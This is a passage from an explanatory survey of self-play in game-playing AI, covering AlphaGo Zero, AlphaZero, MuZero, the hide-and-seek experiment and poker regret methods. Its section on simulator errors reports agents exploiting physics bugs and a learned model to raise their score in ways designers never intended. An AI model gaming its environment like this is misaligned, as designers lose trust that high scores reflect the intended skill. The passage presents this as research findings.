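The search relies on the network it is training, but it adds information from the rules of the game. The network evaluates the current position directly, whereas the search works out the positions each move leads to and applies the network to those. Later positions are often easier to evaluate, because threats have been carried out and some games have finished. In the stone game, a network that had learned only that three stones is a lost position might not recognise four as a winning one, but a search one move deep would find the winning move, which leaves the opponent with three.

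Averaging many evaluations also helps MCTS, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Silver and colleagues point out in the AlphaZero paper that minimax search instead looks for the most extreme scores, so it passes the network's largest errors up to the current position.

Training then adjusts the network to match the result of the search. The next search starts from better priors and values, so it can use its 1,600 simulations to explore better moves. Researchers call this alternation policy iteration. The search improves the policy, and the results of games played with the search show how good the improved policy is. Researchers later used the same loop to train programs that write mathematical proofs.

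This process has room to improve the network because search plays much better than the network alone. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, and 3,055 when its network simply played its most probable move. But a search is not guaranteed to improve on its network. If a value network makes the same mistake across a whole branch, the average will be wrong too, as was liable to happen with Zhou and Riis's program in Nim. The number of simulations also matters, because AlphaZero's rule can fail to improve the policy when the search does not try every available move. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* and proposed a rule that avoids the problem.

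### AlphaGo Zero against its predecessors

The first AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, with the same time limits as in the Seoul match with Lee. It played on one machine with four of Google's AI chips (TPUs), while its opponent used 48. Training took far more computation than playing. At 150 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, the search time for 4.9 million games adds up to about nine years.

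A second version had a network twice as deep and trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues compared it with the earlier programs at five seconds a move.

| Program | Learned first from | Hardware in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
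| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, and a version of it beat the world number one, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Okun, reporting from that match, wrote that the program used a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11.

These scores alone do not show how much human games help or hurt, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network than AlphaGo Lee. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same data. Replacing the older layers with residual layers, a design from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) nonetheless credit the algorithm for most of the gain in power and efficiency.

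A fairer test compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design trained only to imitate human games. The imitation-trained network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero predicted fewer of the professionals' moves, 49% against 54%, so it had learned to play differently from people. It also judged their positions more accurately, as it was better at predicting who would win. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), concluded that reinforcement learning can produce far stronger programs than human knowledge can.

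That experiment compares self-play with pure imitation. It does not test whether self-play works better from a random start or from human games. The match against Master is the closest test of that question. Master used the same learning algorithm and network design but began with human games. It also kept AlphaGo's hand-designed inputs and playouts, so the 89–11 score cannot isolate the effect of the starting point. The results show that Go programs can surpass people without human games, but not that human games hold a program back.

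AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go, including standard sequences of moves in the corners, and later came to play some new variations more often. People learn early about ladders, which are chains of forced moves that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. The original AlphaGo had received the outcome of ladders as an input.

### What "without human knowledge" left in

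Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero received. The most important part was the rules of Go. The program used a version of the scoring rules suited to computers, because human scoring can be ambiguous when play stops before the borders are settled. It also used the fact that the rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, which gave it eight training positions for every one it played.

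The board encoding also involved design choices. The network received a 19-by-19 image with 17 layers. Sixteen showed each side's stones in the current position and the seven before it, and one showed whose turn it was. The network needed the earlier positions because Go forbids certain repetitions. AlphaGo's 48 layers had also included calculated features, such as the number of empty points next to each group of stones.

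In an experiment with AlphaGo's imitating network, a mid-sized version predicted 55.4% of human moves with all 48 input layers and 47.6% with only the stones and a blank layer. Adding how recently each stone was played raised this to 54.7%. This suggests that most of the benefit came from recent history, which AlphaGo Zero kept. The hand-designed features added less than a percentage point, at least for predicting human moves.

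AlphaGo Zero's architecture also helped. It used a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every point on the board. This suits Go, where a local pattern means much the same wherever it appears and neighbouring points affect each other most. The designers also tuned the search settings for strength in Go. These choices don't specify which moves are good, but making all of them required some knowledge of the game.

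### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

Chess and shogi fit this design less well. Pawns move in only one direction, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and many games are drawn. AlphaZero therefore dropped the rotations and reflections. It also estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, with draws counted as 0. It used the same search settings for all three games, except that it scaled the noise to the usual number of legal moves. The encoding still included special rules such as castling. Encoding moves differently gave almost the same final strength, though training was slightly slower.

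Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game and tested it in a 100-game match against a leading program.

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3-day) | 60 | – | 40 |

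The training times are short because thousands of chips generated the games. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing better positions to examine. It also resolved the old worry that self-play suits backgammon better than chess. Randomly chosen moves and noise in the search varied the games, as dice do in backgammon. A deep network could also represent how a piece's value depends on the pieces around it, which KnightCap's weighted sum could not. AlphaZero also played far more games against itself than KnightCap had.

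Chess programmers disputed the first Stockfish result. Each program had one minute per move, and Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that a fixed time per move disabled the code that gives critical positions extra time. He also said the memory was far too small for so many threads, that nobody had properly tested Stockfish with that many, and that the version was a year old. Other critics noted that Stockfish had no opening book, the collection of prepared opening moves that chess programs normally use.

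DeepMind answered with a longer match of 1,000 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) reported the results. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against a version with an opening book.

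The critics were right that the conditions mattered. AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57% in the second, so its lead fell from about 100 Elo points to about 50. But it still won the second match clearly, so the conditions did not fully explain the first result. Comparing the hardware remains difficult because AlphaZero ran on chips designed for neural networks and Stockfish ran on ordinary processors.

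### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero needed the rules both to play its games and to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removed most of the need for the rules when looking ahead. It replaced the exact simulator inside the search with a neural network that learns to predict the consequences of moves.

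MuZero learns three functions. The first turns the current board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third computes move probabilities and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. The search then runs almost as it does in AlphaZero, but through hidden states instead of board positions.

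In training, the model is given a position from a finished game and the next five moves the players made. After each move, its output should match the search probabilities, result and reward for that point in the game. The hidden state only has to support the predictions that the search uses, so it need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. Its model also worked in deeper searches than those used in training. In Go, it performed as well as a search that used the exact rules, even at ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than its training searches. The same algorithm set new records on a collection of 57 Atari video games, which have one player and so did not involve self-play. In Atari, the benefits of searching stopped growing at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser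 and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate there than in Go.

DeepMind described MuZero as working without knowledge of the rules, which is true of its search beyond the first move. The program still got the list of legal moves in the current position from the real game. Deeper in the tree, the search could include illegal moves, but the network soon learned to give almost no probability to moves that never occurred in its games. The search could also continue past the end of a game, where the model was trained to keep predicting the same result. The self-play games still followed the real rules, which determined when they ended and who won. MuZero therefore relaxed one of self-play's assumptions, that the program can compute the consequences of its moves, but it still needed a fast way to play millions of games and a reliable score.

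### Open replications

DeepMind published its methods but did not release the programs, so other people rebuilt them. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, started Leela Zero within weeks of the AlphaGo Zero paper. He estimated that repeating DeepMind's training on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years, and asked volunteers to generate self-play games on their own computers. Facebook researchers trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. It won all 20 games against four leading professionals.

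Leela Chess Zero adapted Leela Zero's code to chess in 2018. In May 2019 it beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. DeepMind had no part in choosing the hardware or conditions, so the result provided the independent confirmation that the first AlphaZero match had lacked. In 2020 Stockfish's developers responded by adding a small neural network to evaluate positions while keeping their fast minimax search. Stockfish has won most of the championship's seasons since, so learned evaluation has proved more durable in chess than MCTS.

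KataGo, a Go program by David Wu, made self-play much cheaper. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reported that it overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, about a fiftieth of the computation. Several changes contributed:

- KataGo searches thoroughly on only about a quarter of its moves and uses only those as policy targets. Quick searches on the other moves finish more games, which gives the value output more results to learn from.
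- During a thorough search it forces extra visits to unlikely moves, then removes those visits from the training target unless the moves prove good. This keeps the exploration from teaching the network to play bad moves.
- The network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point on the board. A game then supplies hundreds of small lessons about where it was won, instead of a single result.
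- Its inputs include some features specific to Go, such as whether a ladder works.

The first two changes could apply to almost any game, but predicting ownership depends on how Go is scored. Part of KataGo's savings in computation therefore came from restoring knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero had left out. AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman play without that knowledge, but it needed more computation to do so.

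## Hide-and-seek and other simulated physical contests (1994 to 2026)

A board-game program chooses from a list of legal moves, but nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do in a simulated physical world, where it applies forces to its body and to the objects around it. Researchers brought self-play into such worlds to see whether competition would produce skills that no one had designed a reward for. The best-known test is OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment. Its agents learned to build forts, to climb into them with ramps and eventually to ride around on boxes, which the designers had not known was possible.

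### Evolved creatures and simulated wrestlers

Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 competed for control of a cube. Each creature had a genetic description that determined both its body, made of jointed blocks, and the network that moved the joints. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight seconds. If they finished at distances d₁ and d₂ from it, the first creature scored

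1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

so it gained both by getting close and by keeping its opponent away. The best fifth of a population of about 300 survived each generation and produced the next one, with random changes. Creatures usually faced the best opponent from the previous generation.

Some creatures pushed the opponent aside and others covered the cube with their bodies. The overall winner batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. In some runs the lead changed many times as each population countered the other's strategy, but in others one side led throughout. Although the population had adapted to its opponents, most creatures moved the same way whatever the opponent did.

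Bansal and colleagues kept the bodies fixed, using a two-legged humanoid and a four-legged "ant", and trained the controllers by reinforcement learning. In sumo, where a wrestler wins by knocking its opponent over or out of the ring, one agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge. In the penalty shoot-out, the kicker learned to feint left and right before shooting. The agents were not rewarded specifically for these moves. Early in training they were rewarded for standing and moving forward, but that doesn't explain the moves, because agents that received this reward throughout training learned worse habits. Sumo wrestlers just stood in the middle of the ring, and kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Both lost to agents that had trained mostly on the reward for winning.

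Bansal and colleagues also measured how much the choice of opponent mattered. They trained sumo wrestlers in four ways and matched them against one another. The table gives the average share of contests that each kind of wrestler won against the other three.

| Opponents used in training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
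| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All earlier versions | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version gave the worst results for both the ant and the humanoid. Bansal and colleagues suggest that very old opponents helped the ants but not the humanoids because an untrained ant can still get in the way in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps. Researchers working on poker and StarCraft later made sampling from past opponents a general remedy for cycling strategies.

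A wrestler that trained for a long time could become good only against the kind of opponent it knew, even when it also trained against older versions of its opponents. Training three policies together, with each facing the others and older versions, made the humanoids more robust but made little difference to the ants.

Some of the skill carried over to a task without an opponent. Bansal and colleagues put a sumo-trained humanoid in a simulated wind and measured how long it stayed upright, up to 500 steps. In the weakest wind it lasted 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for a humanoid that had only learned to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. *CompetEvo* (2024) brought Sims's idea back into these contests by letting the agents' bodies change shape during training.

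### Autocurricula

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) call what happens in such contests an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another by adapting. They illustrate this with a one-player game in which the player places black stones on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a line of stones around the edge, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this into Go.

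Leibo and colleagues wanted a way around what they call the "problem problem": an agent can become only as capable as its tasks require, and people have to build the tasks. In an autocurriculum, the learners supply new tasks themselves. They also explore without trying to, because an agent that keeps choosing whatever has worked best so far still meets new situations as its opponents change what works.

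This process can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Leibo and colleagues therefore distinguish autocurricula in general from those in which innovations accumulate. They suggest that people achieved this accumulation because human culture preserves knowledge for a long time, and they leave open whether artificial agents could achieve it too.

### The hide-and-seek world

A few months later, *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea in a world with objects to use. The world runs in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that Bansal and colleagues had also used. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. At least three of the boxes are long enough to serve as barriers.

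An agent is a simple round body that can push itself in any direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The agent receives the position and speed of anything within a 135-degree cone in front of it, unless something blocks the view. It also has 30 distance sensors around its body.

A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, called the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward. At each later step, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. A hider therefore receives −1 even when only a teammate is seen, which gives it a reason to protect the whole team. The only other part of the reward is a penalty of −10 for going too far outside the play area, so agents receive no reward for touching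 a box or a ramp.

### How the agents trained

Baker and colleagues used the same policy network for every agent on both teams. The network's input identifies which side it is playing for, and each agent acts on its own observations and memory. Agents with separate weights also reached all six stages of strategy, but they needed more games.

They trained the network by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Bansal and colleagues had used too. Like AlphaGo's self-play training, PPO makes actions more likely when they turn out well. It also limits how far one batch of games can change the policy. For each action, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the agent's average choice. Training increases

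min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where clip keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose an agent grabbed a box with probability 0.10 and the advantage was positive. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing until new games have confirmed that grabbing the box helps.

The advantage comes from a second network, which estimates the value V of a situation. Each step produces an error

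δ = reward + 0.998 × V(next) − V(current)

and the advantage of an action is the sum of the errors from that step onwards, with each one counting about 5% less than the one before. These settings matter in hide-and-seek because a hider builds its fort before any rewards arrive. A reward 50 steps later counts for only about 7% of its size in the sum. Locking a box therefore gets most of its credit from the value network, if that network recognizes at once that a locked box improves the hiders' prospects.

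Baker and colleagues made training easier by giving the value network information about everything in the game, including agents and objects hidden from the player. They needed this network only during training, so the agents never had the extra information during a game. When they limited the value network to what the agent could see, training with the same amount of computation did not get past the third stage.

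### Six stages of strategy

The agents went through six stages, and each new strategy gave the other side a reason to change its own.

| Stage | Team that finds it | Total games so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Start of training |
| Building forts | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using ramps | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking ramps away | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Surfing on boxes | Seekers | About 380 million |
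| Locking every box | Hiders | About 458 million |

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased. The hiders then learned to build forts during the preparation phase by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them, which kept the seekers out for the rest of the game. Ramps had been of little use to the seekers until then, but now a seeker that happened to climb one could see over the wall or jump inside, and the seekers learned to do this after another 75 million games. The hiders needed only 10 million more games to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

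The researchers expected the progression to end there. But after about 380 million total games, seekers began bringing a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing the ramp, stepping onto the box and riding it to the fort. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts this last stage at 458 million games.

The hiders' reward did not recover after they learned the last defence, because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Reward was a poor measure of progress, since it can stay flat while both sides improve. Baker and colleagues instead identified the stages by tracking how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

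### What the progression depended on

With the standard settings, training reached ramp defence after 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, which took 34 hours. The general account of the stages gives a somewhat earlier figure of 110 million games. If the rest of training ran at the same speed, all six stages would take about five days.

Each training update used 64,000 short sequences of play. Halving that number slowed training but barely changed how many games it needed. Baker and colleagues report that training with 16,000 or 8,000 sequences "never converged". OpenAI's post on the experiment says only that these runs did not reach the fourth stage in the allotted number of games. This claim is safer, because a longer run might still have reached that stage.

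The variety of the arena also affected how many stages appeared. With random walls, all six appeared even with one agent on each side and boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, the full range of team sizes and boxes produced four stages. One hider against one seeker, also without walls, produced only two, and the hiders learned to run away while holding a box as a shield. This strategy is cruder than building a fort, but it gave the seekers no reason to learn to use ramps.

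Each stage begins when agents find a useful behaviour by chance, so anything that makes such discoveries rarer can stop the sequence. *AutoDIME* (2022), in which a separate program learned to choose the starting layouts, gives this as the reason that larger arenas make tool use harder to discover. The difficulty can grow quickly. In one variant of the game, Baker and colleagues placed food in the middle of the arena and rewarded hiders for eating it unseen. Each piece reappeared somewhere else in a central square once eaten, so the hiders needed a fort around the whole square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, they learned to build one in 15 billion steps. At a fifth they needed 45 billion, and at a quarter they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

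### Errors in the simulator

Box surfing works because an agent can push itself along whether or not it is touching the ground. If it holds the box it is standing on, the box moves with it. A person could not move a box this way. The designers had not made movement depend on touching the ground because they never thought they would need that rule.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, describes other examples from the same project. The first version of the arena had no edge, and hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. They always won, so the researchers enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it. In another version, hiders found that they could push a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, which put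 it permanently out of the seekers' reach.

The score in these cases measured the right thing, since the hiders really were hidden and the surfing seekers really did find them. The fault lay in the simulated world, which allowed moves the designers thought were impossible. Reinforcement learning does not distinguish intended moves from unintended ones. If a rare accident raises the score, training makes it more common, and over hundreds of millions of games even a very rare accident has many chances to occur. Sims had warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would find any error that gave them free energy. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes video outtakes of "unexpected methods of cheating".

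Competition removes some of these tricks but not all of them. An opponent has a reason to counter a trick that lowers its reward, as the hiders did by locking the boxes, but it isn't rewarded for keeping the game realistic. The seekers had no way to counter hiders who ran away forever, and training would have stalled at that point if people had not changed the arena.

An agent can also exploit flaws in a simulation when it has no opponent. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber in which an agent practised inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever shooting, but they didn't help in the real game. MuZero also used a learned model, which it searched to choose moves, but its training games followed the real rules, so a strategy that worked only in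 the model would have lost those games.

In another of Baker and colleagues' variants, the seekers scored by collecting food and the hiders by keeping it from them. The researchers expected large forts around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. This was a legitimate solution to the problem as stated and did not depend on an error in the physics.

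### Competition compared with curiosity

Hide-and-seek is one way to make agents explore without a reward for each skill. Another is to reward novelty directly. Baker and colleagues tried a simple form called count-based exploration, in which an agent with no opponents receives

0.1 / √N

for reaching a state it has visited N times. A first visit is worth 0.1 and a hundredth only 0.01, so the agent keeps looking for unfamiliar states.

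The result depended on what counted as a state. When the count covered only the positions of the boxes, the agent moved around and pushed the boxes a lot. When it also covered their rotation and speed, or everything a hide-and-seek agent observes, the agent moved the boxes much less. Almost every state is new when described in detail, so an agent can collect the reward without doing anything interesting. A more advanced novelty reward, which measures how badly a network predicts the features of a new state, did only slightly better.

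Baker and colleagues conclude that competition may work better in complex worlds because nobody has to pick out the interesting features by hand. The comparison supports this for the methods they tried. But they still had to choose a game in which the score depends on sight lines, which boxes and walls directly affect. The amount of movement is also a rough measure, because moving a box farther is not necessarily more useful.

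### What the agents could do elsewhere

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything general by giving them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They trained three groups of agents on each task and compared them: agents already trained on hide-and-seek, agents already trained by count-based exploration, and agents starting from random weights.

| Task | What the agent must do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
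|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
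| Shelter | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as a random start, but slower to learn |

Hide-and-seek training helped on three of the five tasks, but only slightly. Shelter building was the most revealing failure, because the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games learning to do it. Baker and colleagues believe that the agents' skills were entangled, meaning that the network had no separate box-placing skill that further training could easily adapt to another use. On this view, the gains on the other tasks came from reusing the network's representation of the scene.

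Tests at different points in training fit that explanation. Agents from the sixth stage did 20% better at locking a box and returning than agents from the first, so their memory or navigation had improved. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as later ones. The agents did cope with small changes to their own game. The hiders' reward fell only gradually with up to six hiders or four ramps, more than they had trained with.

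Competition had appeared to teach more in the wind test. Staying upright in wind is much the same problem as staying upright against a wrestler's push, whereas building a shelter around a cylinder requires applying a known skill to a new goal.

### The claim of open-ended growth

Baker and colleagues suggested that self-play with simple rules in a sufficiently complex world "could lead to open-ended growth in complexity", but acknowledged that the range of strategies in their own world was "inherently bounded" and would probably not go beyond the six stages. The evidence for continued growth is weaker still without box surfing and the defence against it, which exist only because of the physics error that lets agents push themselves along in mid-air. With that error corrected, the experiment might well have ended at ramp defence, as the researchers had expected.

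The simulated world, rather than the learning method, limits how far strategies develop in hide-and-seek. Once the hiders have locked everything that can move, the seekers have nothing left to try. Further stages would require more objects, more actions or a different game, and people would have to design them. Leibo and colleagues hoped autocurricula would solve this problem. Hide-and-seek produced four to six rounds of strategy from one set of rules, far more than its designers put in, but people still had to write the rules.

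Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that after the successes in Dota and StarCraft the experiment contained "no groundbreaking methods". That is a fair judgement of the algorithm, which OpenAI had already used for Dota. Igor Mordatch, one of the experiment's designers, thought the use of tools set it apart, since it was hard to imagine a Go program solving problems outside its game. The transfer tests give only modest support to the hope that the hide-and-seek agents could do so.

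### Later versions of hide-and-seek

Other researchers have since used the game as a test. *SRL* (2023) describes a system for running reinforcement learning on more than ten thousand processor cores, and includes a hide-and-seek run with four stages, ending when the hiders lock the ramps. This supports the early part of the progression, though not the last two stages. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) uses a small part of the game to test a faster way of training. The hider's policy never changes, so there is no arms race, and a single seeker only has to learn to use the ramp.

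*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents built on a pretrained AI model. Each agent saw only pictures of the scene and acted by writing short programs. After every round of five games, the hider and the seeker each reviewed their own play and added written lessons to a "playbook" for the next round. In the recorded run, which began with empty playbooks, hiders were building shelters by the fourth round (about 20 games) and seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by the tenth (about 50 games). In 2019, these behaviors took 25 million and 100 million games.

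Chi and colleagues warn that these numbers do not measure how efficiently the two kinds of agent learn. The 2019 agents started with random weights and had to learn by chance that they could climb ramps. A pretrained model's training data already covers ramps and walls, and may well have included accounts of the OpenAI experiment. The model still had to learn to carry out such plans from what it could see. In one game a seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer and tried again. The method is also only loosely self-play, because the opponents improved through their notes while the model stayed the same.

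### Robot football

The obvious use for physical skills learned in simulation is controlling robots. Robots are also the harshest test of the simulator, because a policy that relies on an error in the physics will fail on a real machine. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), a company post from September, describes a humanoid robot that learned football in simulation. Skild AI started from S1, its general model for controlling robots, which had learned largely from human data. The model then played against recent versions of itself in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator, with scoring as its only objective.

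According to Skild AI, the policy could barely walk in its first simulated months and later learned to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. After 140 simulated years of play, the company moved it to a real humanoid and filmed it in a match. If the account is complete, the policy learned without the extra reward for standing and moving that Bansal and colleagues' agents had needed. Starting from a pretrained model might explain this, though a model that could barely walk cannot have helped much with balance.

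Skild AI calls the result a breakthrough and argues that self-play will take robots beyond human ability. The post links to no paper and gives no match scores, fall rates or comparison with a robot trained another way. The videos are evidence that a policy trained by self-play in simulation can control a real humanoid on a pitch, but they do not show how well it plays or how much of its skill came from self-play rather than S1.

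## Cycling strategies and hidden information in poker, Dota 2, StarCraft II and Stratego

Bansal and colleagues' simulated wrestlers did worst when they trained only against the latest version of their opponent. In a game where strategies beat one another in a cycle, such training may never settle on a strategy. Games with hidden information are especially prone to this because good play has to be partly random to keep opponents from exploiting predictable choices. Some programs address the problem by averaging over their past strategies or training against a population of them. Others damp changes in strategy during training, an approach that produced a superhuman Stratego program for less than $8,000.

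### Fictitious play

Suppose a program learning rock-paper-scissors starts by always playing rock, and in each round of training learns a best response to its latest strategy. It learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. After three rounds it is back where it began, even though each version beat the previous one in every game. This kind of training never finds the game's only equilibrium, which is to play each move a third of the time.

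In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses the best response to the opponent's average play over all past rounds, instead of to the opponent's latest strategy. In the table, both players start with rock, and when two moves are equally good they switch to the new one.

| Round | Both play | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Best response to the average |
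|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | Paper |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | Paper |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | Paper or scissors |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | Scissors |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | Scissors |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | Scissors or rock |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | Rock |
| 8 | Rock | 3, 2, 3 | Rock |
| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | Rock or paper |
| 10 | Paper | 4, 3, 3 | Paper |

After round 2, for example, the average opponent plays half rock and half paper. Paper wins half its games against that opponent and draws the rest, which is better than rock or scissors would do. The shares of the three moves are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after ten rounds, and 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 after a hundred. The exploitability of the average after n rounds is 1/n, so it is 1 after the first round, 0.1 after ten and 0.01 after a hundred.

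The moves keep cycling, in runs of three, and an opponent who knew that the latest strategy was rock could win every game. Only the average approaches equilibrium, because each best response here is a single move and the equilibrium is a mixture. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, but this doesn't hold for games in general. To use the average, a program has to keep its old policies and pick one at random before each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture.

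### Regret and poker

Hidden information makes such mixtures necessary in far more complicated games. Suppose a poker pot holds one chip, and a player who is equally likely to have a winning or a losing card may bet one more. The opponent can't see the card and must call or fold if the player bets. The opponent should always fold if the player bets only with winning cards, and always call if the player bets with every card. In equilibrium, the player bets with all the winning cards and half the losing ones. One bet in three is then a bluff, so the opponent breaks even on average by risking one chip to win two.

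The value of betting with a losing card therefore depends on how often the player would have bet with a winning one. AlphaZero's search doesn't account for what a player would have done in a different position with different cards, so it can't determine how often to bluff.

Poker programs solved this with regret minimization. A player's regret for a move is how much more it would have earned in total by always making that move. If a player chooses rock and loses to paper, it has a regret of 1 for paper, which would have drawn, and 2 for scissors, which would have won. Under a rule called regret matching, the player chooses each move with probability proportional to its positive regret, so it next chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with 2/3.

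Low regret on both sides leads to equilibrium in a zero-sum game. Let v be the first player's average score, and ā and b̄ the two players' average strategies. If neither player's regret per round exceeds ε, then

best score against b̄ ≤ v + ε

worst score of ā ≥ v − ε

The second line uses the fact that the second player's gains are the first player's losses. Subtracting it from the first line removes v and leaves a gap of at most 2ε, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by abandoning its average strategy. The argument does not cover the last strategy, because regret is a total over all the rounds.

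Counterfactual regret minimization extends this to poker. The program plays both sides and keeps separate regrets for each combination of its own cards and the betting so far. It weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that situation.

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, used this approach to solve a simplified version of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. During play, it worked out the later stages of each hand in more detail. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. Their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. The equilibrium guarantee doesn't cover six-player games, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results.

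These methods depend on there being little hidden information. A hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible two-card hands, few enough for a program to consider them all. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. Stratego, a board game with concealed pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

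### Making the latest policy converge

Keeping or imitating every past policy is awkward when each one is a large neural network. Regularized methods make the latest policy itself converge by penalizing it for moving away from a reference policy, such as one that chooses at random. One such method, magnetic mirror descent, changes the probability π(a) of each move as follows when the reference is uniformly random:

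new π(a) ∝ [π(a) × exp(η × q(a))]^(1/(1 + ητ))

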